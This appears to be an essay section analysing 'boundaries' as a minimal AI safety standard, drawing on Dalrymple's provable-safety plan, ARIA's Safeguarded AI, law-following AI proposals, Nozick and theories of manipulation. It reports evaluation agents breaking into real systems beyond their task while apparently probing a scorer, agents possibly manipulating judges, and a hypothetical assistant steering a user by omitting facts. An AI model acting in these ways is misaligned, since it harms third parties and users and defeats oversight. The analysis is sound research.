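1. AI systems help scientists write a mathematical model of the world. People must understand this model as well as they understand existing science.
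2. Other AI systems help people express their requirements in the model's language. Q belongs here.
3. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for what the AI does in each situation.
4. A checking program tries to prove that the policy very probably meets the requirements. Clever AI systems may make the search for a proof faster, but the proof's correctness may not depend on them.
5. A solver picks a policy that is a fair compromise between the people involved, and they review it before anyone deploys it.

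The policy would run for a limited time, perhaps some decades, so that it didn't settle the future for good.

The model in the first step contains many probability distributions, because scientists are often unsure which one is right. Suppose an AI plans to treat a city's water with a new disinfectant, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance of poisoning anyone. Under three distributions that differ on how the chemical behaves in old pipes, the chance is 0.1%, 0.2% and 2%. A planner that weighted them equally would go ahead, because the average is about 0.8%. Dalrymple's checker rejects the plan because the chance exceeds 1% under one of them.

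Such a proof still covers only what is in the models. If none of them includes corroded pipes, the checker cannot detect that the disinfectant reacts with rust. Dalrymple used to criticise Stuart Russell's work on provably beneficial AI for this reason, but came to think good enough models were plausible.

A commenter who tried to summarise the plan argued that finding a policy that satisfies the theorem is more or less the task of building and aligning a general AI, and that any system able to find one will also put the theorem's wording under adversarial pressure. Dalrymple expected that if one of his assumptions was false, people would notice before deployment, and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is plausible if no proof can be found, but less so if the specification leaves something out, because the checker would then prove that a dangerous policy meets it.

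### Violence, pandemics and cancer

Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin, who published a long explanation of the plan in April 2023, described what a specification based on boundaries would include. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (Lakin, 2023) quotes them. ("MVP" is short for minimum viable product, the simplest version of something that works.) They said the AI would make sure that people don't die of violence or pandemics, since a bullet or a virus enters the body from outside. It probably would not stop them from dying of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the body's boundary, and going in to remove it would conflict with the rule that boundaries stay intact.

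The line between these cases depends on the cause of the disease. A man who gets lung cancer from a neighbour's asbestos dust has had something put into his body. A guard might therefore clean up the asbestos but ignore a man whose lung cancer came from chance mutations, although both men have the same illness and want the same treatment. This omission is serious in a general theory of what matters, but not in a safety specification, because cancer does not threaten to kill everyone.

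Air is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. An AI that used up the atmosphere's oxygen to run its factories would kill everyone without putting anything into their bodies. Critch's definition measures influences that bypass the senses, and suffocation might count as one. But a specification that listed only intrusions would not cover it, so the second arrow would fail.

Lakin raised this gap in a 2024 dialogue with Dalrymple, suggesting that protecting boundaries would provide a lot of what "safety" should mean but not all of it, and that clean air, clean water and a "tractably small set" of other things would need separate clauses. Dalrymple agreed. He had already written in 2022 that the specification should guarantee some minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

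Separate clauses weaken one of the idea's main attractions, which is that a boundary rule can cover dangers nobody has thought of, because it applies to any weapon or germ that gets through the skin. A list of necessities covers only what is on it. If the designers remember air and water but forget temperature, the AI may heat the planet. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* includes a stronger objection, that no finite set of such rules would ensure humanity's survival. The oxygen case doesn't prove this, but it does show that someone has to argue that the list is complete, and so far it is only a hope that the list would be "tractably small".

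Dalrymple also wants boundaries to protect more than survival. He told Lakin that his ultimate goal was to formalise bans on doing harm, on disrespecting people's autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding humans from cooperation. He took these three categories from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*. These bans can conflict, since an AI that stops a person from taking a risk prevents harm but disrespects her autonomy.

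### The surgeon and the scalpel

A patient with a tumour agrees to an operation, and a surgeon picks up a scalpel. An AI that only locates her skin and keeps blades out of it would stop the surgeon. Dalrymple used this example in the dialogue to show why locating and protecting boundaries isn't enough. The patient and the surgeon would have no way to call off an "overzealous boundary-protector".

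He discussed Critch's idea of boundary protocols as a remedy. As Lakin understood it from an earlier conversation, an AI would find the protocol that governs a boundary and follow it, and all its cooperation with other agents would then be safe. The protocol would let the patient open her boundary to one surgeon for one operation. Dalrymple thought this would be strictly better than his own version if it worked. But he did not see how to fill in the mathematics, and he hoped Critch could do so with the help of a workshop.

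A protocol would have to settle questions about consent that Critch's definition left open, such as whether the surgeon may remove a second growth he finds during the operation, and who speaks for the patient while she is under anaesthetic. The guard would also need to detect whether her signature was forged or her family pressured her into signing.

This matters much less for an AI that only respects boundaries. If it is unsure whether a patient has consented to surgery, it can hold off on operating and ask her. An AI that guards boundaries against others must either allow what may be an assault or stop what may be a cure, and either choice could kill her.

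### From staying out to standing guard

Dalrymple has described both kinds of AI. In August 2023 he proposed keeping highly capable systems in a box and using them only to produce plans for limited tasks that provably don't violate "the natural boundaries of humans". This restricts the AI's own plans, much as the minimal standard does. A year earlier he had described a "night watchman Singleton" for the time after the acute risk period. A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. Dalrymple's would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing else. Everyone could then have an AI of their own, because the watchman would stop them from going to war. But he added that a single failure in the watchman could ruin everything.

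Guarding boundaries requires powers that respecting them does not. An AI can respect the boundaries of a million people by doing nothing. To stop one of them from growing a dangerous virus at home, an AI guard must know what is in people's kitchens and garages without being invited in, and it must be able to make the culprit stop. Dalrymple accepted the second requirement in February 2023, when he wrote that a night watchman able to "credibly threaten force" was necessary where AIs with alien minds might arise, although perhaps it should only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. That last condition would presumably rule out punishing an attacker for revenge but still allow the guard to use force on his body to disarm him.

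He also sketched an objective for the watchman. Its score would be set by the worst-off citizen, counting both how badly others have violated that person's boundaries and how far they fall short of basic natural resources. A citizen with no violations and no shortfall would score zero.

An example shows how intrusive such a goal could be. Suppose the watchman learns that one of a million citizens will attack a neighbour tonight, but not which one. It can find the attacker only by searching every home. Suppose also that a search scores −1 for the resident, an assault scores −3 for the victim, and everyone has enough resources.

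| | Worst-off citizen | Total over all citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Search nobody | −3 | −3 |
| Search every home | −1 | −1,000,000 |

The watchman searches every home because that improves the position of the worst-off person. Nozick's side constraint would forbid the searches. The utilitarianism of rights would too, because a million searches add up to a far greater violation of rights than one assault. In this case, the watchman's goal is more intrusive than either.

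A few tweets should not be treated as a finished design. Lakin reported that Dalrymple imagined an AI that minimises boundary violations, but Lakin disagreed with implementing the idea that way. A footnote in Dalrymple's 2022 post also limits the danger at first. While the AI is building planetary-scale infrastructure, its designers would score only the difference its own actions make, so an assault it failed to prevent would not count against it. But the footnote applies only for a fixed period. After that, the AI would presumably be scored on the state of the world, including what people do to one another.

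The phrase "night watchman" comes from Nozick. In a 2023 discussion, D'Alessandro told Critch and Dalrymple that their approach "shares lots of DNA" with libertarian philosophy, and advised people interested in boundaries to read Nozick and others before reinventing everything. A reply, almost certainly by Dalrymple since "night watchman" was his phrase, confirmed that he had taken it from Nozick.

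However, Nozick's watchman differs from Dalrymple's in what it may do to prevent violations. Side constraints bind Nozick's state as they bind everyone else. It has only the powers that individuals had and could hand over, so if no citizen may search a million homes to find one attacker, the state may not do it on their behalf. Dalrymple's watchman, by contrast, aims to reduce violations, with no limits on the means unless its designers add some.

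Dalrymple's citizens could also include AIs, which would change what other parts of the minimal standard imply. Retraining an AI crosses no boundary if machines have none, but a watchman that counted some AIs as citizens might have to prevent their retraining. Nozick's state is also one of many, and its citizens can leave or overthrow it, whereas a singleton has no rival. The guard's power would be an objection even if the guard never misused it.

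### What became of the idea in Safeguarded AI

In 2024, Dalrymple got the chance to build part of his plan when the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research, made him director of Safeguarded AI, a programme that now has £59 million. He marked his 2022 post as largely outdated and pointed readers to the programme's thesis instead.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a more modest version of the architecture. A "gatekeeper" AI works out the consequences of another AI's proposed actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. As in the original plan, people check a model of the world, write a specification and ask for proof. The first uses would be ordinary, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

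That specification's example is a limit on the probability of harm, and it includes no boundaries in the sense of a line around a person. For any way of filling in the unknowns under which a person would have stayed unhurt if the AI had done nothing, the probability that she is injured with the AI running must stay below a set figure. Because this tests only for harm, compared with inaction, an AI that read every tenant's letters would pass. People could use the modelling language to define a clause against reading letters, but neither Dalrymple's thesis nor its successor proposes one.

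The surgeon's problem also remains. A surgical robot cuts a patient who would not have been cut if it had done nothing, so somebody has to define "injured" to exclude operations she has agreed to. The programme did plan for groups of stakeholders to decide together which risks are acceptable, but that collective decision gives no individual patient the power to waive her protection.

During the programme, the specifications were to focus on harm that a system might cause from within. Dalrymple kept the guard as a distant aim, with defending humanity against rogue AIs as one "eventual application" of such systems. He hoped scientists worldwide would come to agree that this defence was possible in under fifteen years, with enough profit along the way for countries to agree to use powerful AI only inside systems with safety guarantees.

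The programme has since moved further away from this. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reported that Dalrymple had cancelled the £18 million part that was to develop specialised machine learning. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the necessary abilities would arrive without the programme's help. He later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

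Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. In it, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and turns to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Specifications can still include an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The thesis doesn't mention personal boundaries, boundary protocols or a night watchman.

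According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, by late 2026 the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones. ARIA was also inviting more teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team would then attack that software.

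None of this tests the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, because no project has written down a candidate for Q and tried to show that it would keep humanity alive. The closest the programme comes to a boundary is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which was Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in a 2025 interview. A firewall was one of Critch's original examples of a boundary, but it encloses a computer network, and proving that it works requires no theory of consent.

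## Property and other legal rights as the line

An AI could find the edge of a person's body without consulting the law, but the physical features of most property don't show who owns it or who may use it. A bicycle looks the same whether its rider bought, borrowed or stole it, and the line between two gardens may run through an unbroken lawn. A firewall shows where a computer network ends, but not who owns the network or who may log in. If the minimal standard is to protect property, it needs another way to define the boundaries, and the obvious source is the law.

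Bajgar and Horenovsky worked out a detailed way to use rights as the line. They start from the observation that a list of rights decides few cases by itself, because drafters keep charters abstract so that people can agree on them. Two countries can both protect property and still disagree about whether a landlord may change the locks on a tenant who owes three months' rent. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define conduct as complying with human rights if a particular system of adjudication would judge that it does. The definition also covers plans that nobody has carried out, so an AI can apply it before acting.

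### What a court would decide

A court has to decide which rights a situation involves and whether an interference with them was lawful, even when the case is close. Suppose water is coming through a ceiling in the landlord's building, the tenant upstairs isn't answering, and the landlord's agent sends a plumber into her flat. The agent has interfered with her control of the flat, but a court might well find that the emergency justified it.

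This standard is looser than Nozick's side constraints because courts treat most human rights as qualified, weighing them against other rights and public interests. The right not to be tortured is a rare exception. Bajgar and Horenovsky think an AI could learn to imitate this weighing, but they exclude the owner's goal from it. For example, the agent may consider the damage to the downstairs tenant's carpet, but not the landlord's wish to look round.

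Courts would hear only a small share of cases. For the rest, the AI would predict how a court would rule and drop any plan likely to lose. The proposal sketches a system in which countries agree on a convention listing the protected rights, national courts do most of the enforcement against companies, and an international agency helps keep decisions consistent. It covers only civilian AI.

### A penalty that is high but finite

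An agent that refused every act with any chance of violating a right could do nothing, since even delivering a parcel might injure somebody. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that the law avoids this problem by attaching a finite penalty even to absolute prohibitions, so people can weigh a tiny risk of incurring it when they plan. Their AI would similarly estimate the probability that a plan violates a right, multiply this by a penalty that reflects how serious the violation is, and subtract the result from the plan's reward. A risk of cutting off someone's little finger would reduce the reward less than an equal risk of killing her. The AI would reject any plan above a very low level of risk.

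The article also suggests a penalty of *R* / *p*, where *R* is the most the agent could ever earn from its task. It describes *p* as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula works only if *p* is the largest risk of violation that people will accept.

Suppose the landlord's agent could earn at most £10,000, and people will accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 that it unlawfully enters a flat. The penalty is then £10 million. A plan with a 1 in 500 chance of an unlawful entry has an expected penalty of £20,000, which is more than the agent could earn, so it drops the plan. A plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance has an expected penalty of £100, and the agent goes ahead if it expects to earn more than that.

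The penalty grows with the largest gain available, because a large enough gain could outweigh a fixed penalty. It therefore works only if there is a largest gain. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of an owner who wants as many happy descendants as possible. Designers could compress the scores, so that 100 descendants count as 90 points and 1,000 as 99, but this changes which gambles the agent takes. The owner may well prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants, worth 250 on average, to a 50% chance of 100, worth 50 on average. In points, the first is worth about 25 and the second 45, so the agent would choose the second. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave open whether every task can have a sensible upper limit.

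### Why only negative rights

Bajgar and Horenovsky see no need for every AI to provide pensions or health care, and they think countries are more likely to agree on negative rights than on positive ones. They argue that even an authoritarian government doesn't want AI systems violating rights in its streets on their own initiative. That seems right, but it doesn't protect citizens whose government orders an AI to violate their rights.

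Negative rights also make it easier for an agent to comply when courts disagree. Respecting a negative right only requires holding back, so an agent that doesn't know which court will judge it can avoid anything that any of them might condemn. Positive duties can be impossible to satisfy together, as when one court tells a hospital's AI to give the last bed to one patient and another tells it to give the bed to someone else.

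### Learning to predict judges

AI systems have plenty of material to learn from. The European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments. Bajgar and Horenovsky would add statutes, legal commentary, observation of what people avoid doing, and feedback from human supervisors on real and hypothetical plans. They expect private firms to supply much of the training data, and perhaps to sell ready-made modules that act as automated lawyers.

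They also ran a small experiment with GPT-3, an early large language model. They described a recommender system that would draw users into conspiracy theories and asked whether this violated the spirit of human rights. GPT-3 answered that it did, citing freedom of thought. They didn't claim that this ability was robust. Models have since become much better at interpreting law, but several sources of error don't depend on that skill.

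One problem with relying on past judgments is that the defendants are mostly people, companies and governments, and few cases concern a program that can send ten thousand letters in a night. Past judgments also reflect the prejudices of their time. Their statements of the facts often lean toward the outcome, and critics of an early system for predicting human rights cases objected that its input was published at the same time as the decisions. An agent has to describe its own plan before any judge has seen it, and there may be nobody else to argue the other side.

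Searching for the most profitable plan makes a predictor's errors worse, so even a predictor that is nearly always right can lead to a violation. Suppose the landlord's agent considers 1,000 ways to raise income, of which 100 are unlawful, and its predictor wrongly clears one unlawful plan in a hundred, so one gets through. If breaking the law pays well, that plan may be the most profitable one left, in which case the agent will choose it. Bajgar and Horenovsky want designers to train the AI on its task and the penalty together, so that it has no reason to treat rights as an obstacle to get around.

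The agent might also try to influence the judges. As one remedy, Bajgar and Horenovsky discuss choosing at random whether a plan goes ahead. If it doesn't, a later and better-equipped tribunal judges the description, and the agent has had no chance to act on anyone. Tribunals could also increase a penalty years later if they uncovered a deception. Bajgar and Horenovsky still count manipulation among the main unsolved problems of their proposal.

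### Law-following AI and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) widen the line from a short list of rights to a broad set of existing laws. They contrast a law-following agent, which is loyal to its owner only within the law, with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its owner when it expects to get away with it. They want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them any rights. Their case is strongest for government, where officials' immunity weakens the threat of later lawsuits. They would require AI agents used in government to pass a test of lawfulness before deployment.

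They don't ask an agent to obey every law. Not murdering people matters more than not jaywalking, and they think an agent should sometimes be free to do something that may turn out to be illegal, partly because legal systems need some disobedience in order to develop. They put criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law first. (Tort law lets people sue over wrongs such as negligence and trespass.)

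O'Keefe and colleagues like the idea of having an agent predict how courts would rule, since an agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach wild conclusions and act on them. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court, so there may be no judgment to predict. They add that an agent predicting its own trial must ignore the chance that it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to pardon it, because these would change the result without making the act lawful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) comes from a meeting where more than forty scholars took up the research agenda.

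*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) reverses the default in the other two proposals, which let an agent do whatever the law doesn't forbid. Under Ahn's principle, an agent may take actions with outside consequences only within boundaries that somebody has authorised in advance. Ahn takes the idea from the Book of Genesis, where God forbids the fruit of one tree. The comparison is loose, since Adam could eat from every other tree, whereas Ahn's principle forbids any action with outside consequences that hasn't been authorised.

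A separate program, which the AI cannot alter, checks each proposed action and allows it, holds it or blocks it. For example, it might hold a payment to an outside account until a second person approves. If the program can't tell whether a risky and irreversible action is permitted, it must not allow the action. Ahn treats legality as a minimum, because an organisation can comply with every regulation and still treat people unjustly. Ahn has not built the system and reports no data.

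| Proposal | Where the line comes from | What happens in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Bajgar and Horenovsky | What a named system of adjudication would decide | The agent chooses a safer plan, asks a person or waits |
| O’Keefe and colleagues | Existing law, above all criminal, constitutional and basic tort law | The agent may sometimes run a legal risk |
| Ahn | Permissions that an accountable authority sets in advance | A separate program holds the action |

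Suppose the landlord owns the internet routers in the flats, and his agent could run its own calculations on them at night, using electricity that the tenants pay for. No court has ruled on anything similar. Under the first proposal, the agent estimates how a court would rule. Under the second, it looks for a law that applies and may go ahead if the risk seems small. Under the third, it leaves the routers alone until someone with the authority adds them to its list. The third proposal is the safest in a new situation, but it makes the agent less useful, and it gives the tenants no added protection if the landlord writes the list.

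### Those who make the law can move the line

Laws differ between countries and often lag behind new problems. An agent can handle the differences by following the strictest rule, though it then gives up some acts that are lawful where it works. The lag is harder to deal with. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a 2026 paper on designing AI systems to comply with law, points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but damaging at an AI's speed and scale. For example, large numbers of trading agents could learn to evade the rules against market manipulation. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, which is difficult to apply to a program. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt.

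The most serious weakness, which legal slavery exposed, is that people with power can write the law to suit themselves. In December 1938, a German decree let officials order Jewish owners to sell their businesses and land. An AI can object to a legally permitted assault because a person's body is her own regardless of the law, but it has much less basis for objecting to a legally permitted seizure of property, since ownership is defined by law.

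O'Keefe and colleagues reply that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. Legislators need broad support to pass it, and independent courts can strike it down. A company's own choice of values for its AI reflects very few people. This is a good argument where those institutions work, but the case for an independent line is strongest where they have failed. Bajgar and Horenovsky would place their convention above ordinary statutes, which helps, but they acknowledge that negotiators might weaken it and that a country might ignore it.

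Law-following AI agents would also make control of the law more valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes the law for every such agent at once. Today, a mistaken ruling passes through thousands of officials and lawyers, some of whom delay, argue or appeal, but a million agents might all comply the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about these agents to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

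### Buying what is left

An agent could obey every property rule and still acquire nearly everything. Suppose a landlord tells his agent to buy every flat in town that comes up for sale. Each seller agrees and receives the full price. After twenty years the landlord owns almost every home, and the agent has crossed nobody's boundary. AI systems could do the same with farmland or power stations, faster than any human buyer, and could also be the first to claim things nobody owns yet.

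Locke held that a person could make unowned land his own by working on it, at least where he left "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick called this condition the Lockean proviso and asked, in the seventh chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, how strict it should be. If everyone must leave something for the next person to claim, the last person to take land breaks the rule. The person before him then also broke it, by leaving him nothing he could rightfully take, and so on back to the first claim. Nozick therefore chose a weaker version, under which a claim is invalid if it makes other people worse off by ending their free use of the thing. Someone who arrives too late to claim any land has no complaint if she lives at least as well as she would have if the land had stayed unowned.

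Even this version forbids anyone to claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, or to buy up all the drinkable water in the world. Nozick attached the condition to property permanently, so that owners cannot escape it by selling to one another or acting together. The condition would also cover the earlier case of an AI that used up the air's oxygen.

The proviso does little to stop the landlord, though, because its baseline is so low. Nozick compared people's situation with life without private ownership. He thought a market society was so much more productive that the proviso would matter only in a catastrophe or somewhere like a desert island. Suppose a family would live on the equivalent of £1,000 a year if all land were common, and lives on £30,000 now. If AI buyers drove up the price of everything the family needs until its income bought only what £5,000 buys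 today, it would still be above the baseline. Nozick also didn't count losses from competition, so an AI could put every human shopkeeper out of business by charging less without violating the proviso.

Nozick admitted that the choice of baseline needed more work. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that if one person had not claimed the land, it would not necessarily have stayed in common ownership by default. Somebody else might have claimed it and managed it better, or people might have owned it jointly and shared the proceeds. Under Nozick's rule, whoever claims a resource first can keep nearly all the gain, and an AI would often be first.

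A higher baseline, such as people's present standard of living, would protect them better but would also forbid a lot of ordinary competition. Competition law offers a middle course, since it can stop a buyer from taking over a market. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave it out of their framework because a monopoly need not violate anyone's human rights. O'Keefe and colleagues don't include it among the laws they prioritize, though their proposal doesn't prevent a legislature from adding it.

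### How AI agents have treated other people's systems

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, so it is a fairly simple test of whether agents respect property. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

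Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet 19 times, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to the institute's breakdown, quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The split also depends on how many runs each model had. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says the attempts failed and no real-world harm is known.

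In September, the institute reported on a fully simulated exercise. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026).

These numbers don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. The July exercise tested hacking ability, and CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, neither model was on sale in the form the institute tested. OpenAI's filters were off in September too, and the targets had no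 real owners. The July exercise counted any unsanctioned action, while the September one counted completed attacks, so the higher figure doesn't show that agents got worse over the summer. The gap between Astra and Sol within the September exercise is more informative.

The cases still support the claim by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents won't follow the law by default. An agent didn't need a subtle prediction about a court to see that these acts were off limits, at least if it knew its targets were real. The institute is unsure how far Mythos 5 knew that they were. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise will get the wrong answer even from a perfect predictor of judgments, because it will ask about a case with no victim. Bajgar and Horenovsky would give the predictor the agent's own understanding of the situation, so the check could repeat the mistake. A separate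 gate like Ahn's could block the connection simply because the company was not on the list.

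## Coercion, deception and manipulation of decisions

An AI agent can take over people's decisions without touching their property, simply by talking to them. But every conversation changes what somebody thinks, so a rule against changing minds would stop an assistant from answering a question about train times. Protecting the sphere of decisions therefore requires a test that separates ordinary influence from invasion. The main candidates are tests for coercion, deception and manipulation, and each handles some cases badly.

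### Threats and the baseline

Nozick proposed conditions for coercion in a 1969 paper, which *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* from E-International Relations summarises. To coerce someone into not doing something, a person must knowingly threaten to act if she does it. The threat must make doing it substantially less attractive, and he must make the threat for that purpose, intending her to realise this. A successful bluff can meet these conditions, so an AI agent could coerce a tenant by threatening something it cannot do.

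A threat would leave the person worse off than some baseline, while an offer would leave her better off. In an example from Nozick, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, because the owner should never beat him.

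The landlord's agent could make a similar proposal. Suppose the boiler in one flat has been broken all winter, the lease requires the landlord to fix it, and the agent tells the tenant that a plumber will come once she agrees to leave in June. The agent is offering her a warm flat compared with the past few months, but compared with what the lease guarantees, it is withholding a repair she is owed in order to get her out.

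The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed asking what would happen without the proposer's own contribution. This gives the right answer about the slave, since without the owner there would be no beating. On a simple reading, it gives the wrong answer about the boiler, which would stay broken without the agent.

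Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion is the best-known defence of a moral baseline, which is set by what the proposer owes the other person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice between them depended on what was at issue. The notes mention a rival account under which Smith would be coercing his neighbour Jones if he offered to give up watching television, which Jones hates, for a fee. A moral baseline avoids this result because Smith is free to watch as much television as he likes.

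A moral baseline suits the minimal standard, which already needs an account of what belongs to whom. Under this baseline, an agent coerces someone if it threatens to cross her boundary, or to withhold something she is owed, unless she complies. But this test doesn't cover threats to do things the agent is free to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of Irving, who lets Tonya know that he will sulk or end their friendship if she makes the wrong choice. Nobody has a right to Irving's friendship, so he isn't threatening to withhold anything he owes her. The test also wouldn't count it as coercion if an AI companion turned cold whenever its user made plans with friends.

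### False beliefs caused on purpose

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the core of most definitions of deception as the intention to make someone believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. The agent that gives a tenant the wrong date for the end of her lease fits this description, but so can someone who says only true things. The paper gives the example of telling a person about real, recent plane crashes to keep her off a plane.

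If she concludes that flying is more dangerous than driving, she has a false belief and the test detects the deception. But she may know the odds and stay at home because she can't stop picturing the wreckage. The test then detects no deception, because she believes nothing false. It also misses careless errors. A language model that repeats a mistake from its training data can mislead thousands of people without any intent to deceive them.

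### Four marks of manipulation

Manipulators often depend on their victims' reasoning. For example, a politician might put biblical phrases into his speeches, hoping that religious voters will conclude he is like them. This is a difficulty for philosophers who define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason.

Another account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that he himself thinks she shouldn't. *Interpersonal Manipulation* credits this account with avoiding the counterexamples to its rivals, but rejects it too. The account would also be hard to apply to an AI, because someone would first have to work out which norms the AI accepts.

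Carroll and colleagues reviewed these debates with AI systems in mind and found that definitions of manipulation depend on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training, as when a recommender system gets more reward by making its users more predictable. But a system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

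The intent requirement is meant to separate accidents from a systematic pattern. Without it, a single random experiment during training could count as manipulation. On this definition, a system intends an effect if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Applying the requirement takes a way to measure intent, and researchers have not agreed on one.

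Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. Nagging is hard to place in this division because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among manipulative tactics, yet it isn't hidden and need not involve a threat. It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of, since she may know that she is talking to an AI but not how its makers trained it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires.

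Some manipulation may do good, even though harm seems to be the most important mark of manipulation. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations because many people never bother to change it, but critics can still object that this bypasses people's deliberation. When an AI changes someone's political views, people will disagree about whether it harmed that person.

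More recent work still treats covertness as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her.

### A truthful case for leaving a job

Suppose a hospital pharmacist gives an AI assistant her contract and asks whether she should leave her job. She doesn't know that a recruitment company runs the assistant and earns a fee whenever a user changes employer. The assistant accurately tells her that her pay is below the local average, that three colleagues have left this year, and that many pharmacists suffer from burnout. It leaves out the £6,000 bonus that her contract promises if she stays another four months, and she resigns.

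| Test | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | No threat | Nothing in the conversation as described |
| Deception | Unclear | Whether the assistant meant her to think that leaving now would cost nothing |
| Incentive | Probably present | Whether its training rewarded it for earning fees |
| Intent | Unclear | Whether it left out the bonus in order to earn the fee |
| Covertness | Present | Telling her about the fee and the bonus |
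| Harm | A loss of £6,000 | A much better job elsewhere |

An investigator could look for intent by changing the assistant's payoff, much as Kenton and colleagues moved the mouse's cheese. If the company retrained the assistant to earn a fee when users stayed, and it then began to mention the bonus, its earlier omission of the bonus would look deliberate. Dwelling on burnout until she dreads another winter at the hospital would also match a tactic described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where someone draws a person's attention to a feature of an option that she fears and heightens the fear.

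The minimal standard allows the landlord's agent to keep quiet about a housing subsidy, but the tenant never asked the agent for advice. The pharmacist did ask the assistant, and she had good reason to think it would mention anything important in her contract. By choosing which facts she saw, the assistant controlled her decision much as the car dealer controls a buyer's when he winds back the odometer. This is a fairly strong case for calling the omission a boundary crossing, even though every sentence the assistant wrote was true.

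### Taking away the incentive

Designers can try to build an AI that gains nothing from manipulation, without having to define manipulation precisely. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. The paper's method stops the AI from earning reward through its effects on the delicate part.

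An ordinary agent scores an action *a* by its expected reward, including any reward that comes from changing the delicate state *Z*:

ordinary score = expected *R*(*a*, *Z* after *a*).

A path-specific objective replaces the second term with the state that would have followed some default action *d*:

path-specific score = expected *R*(*a*, *Z* after *d*).

For example, suppose the recruitment company earns £5,000 if the pharmacist resigns. She has a 20% chance of resigning after a balanced answer and a 60% chance after the selective one. The ordinary scores are £1,000 and £3,000, so the assistant gives the selective answer. If the designers treat her attitude to her job as delicate and the balanced answer as the default, the calculation uses 20% for both answers. Each then scores £1,000, so steering her does not raise the assistant's score.

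It also gains nothing by advising her well, because good advice works by changing her mind too. The designers would need to reward something else, such as whether the answer covers the important terms of her contract.

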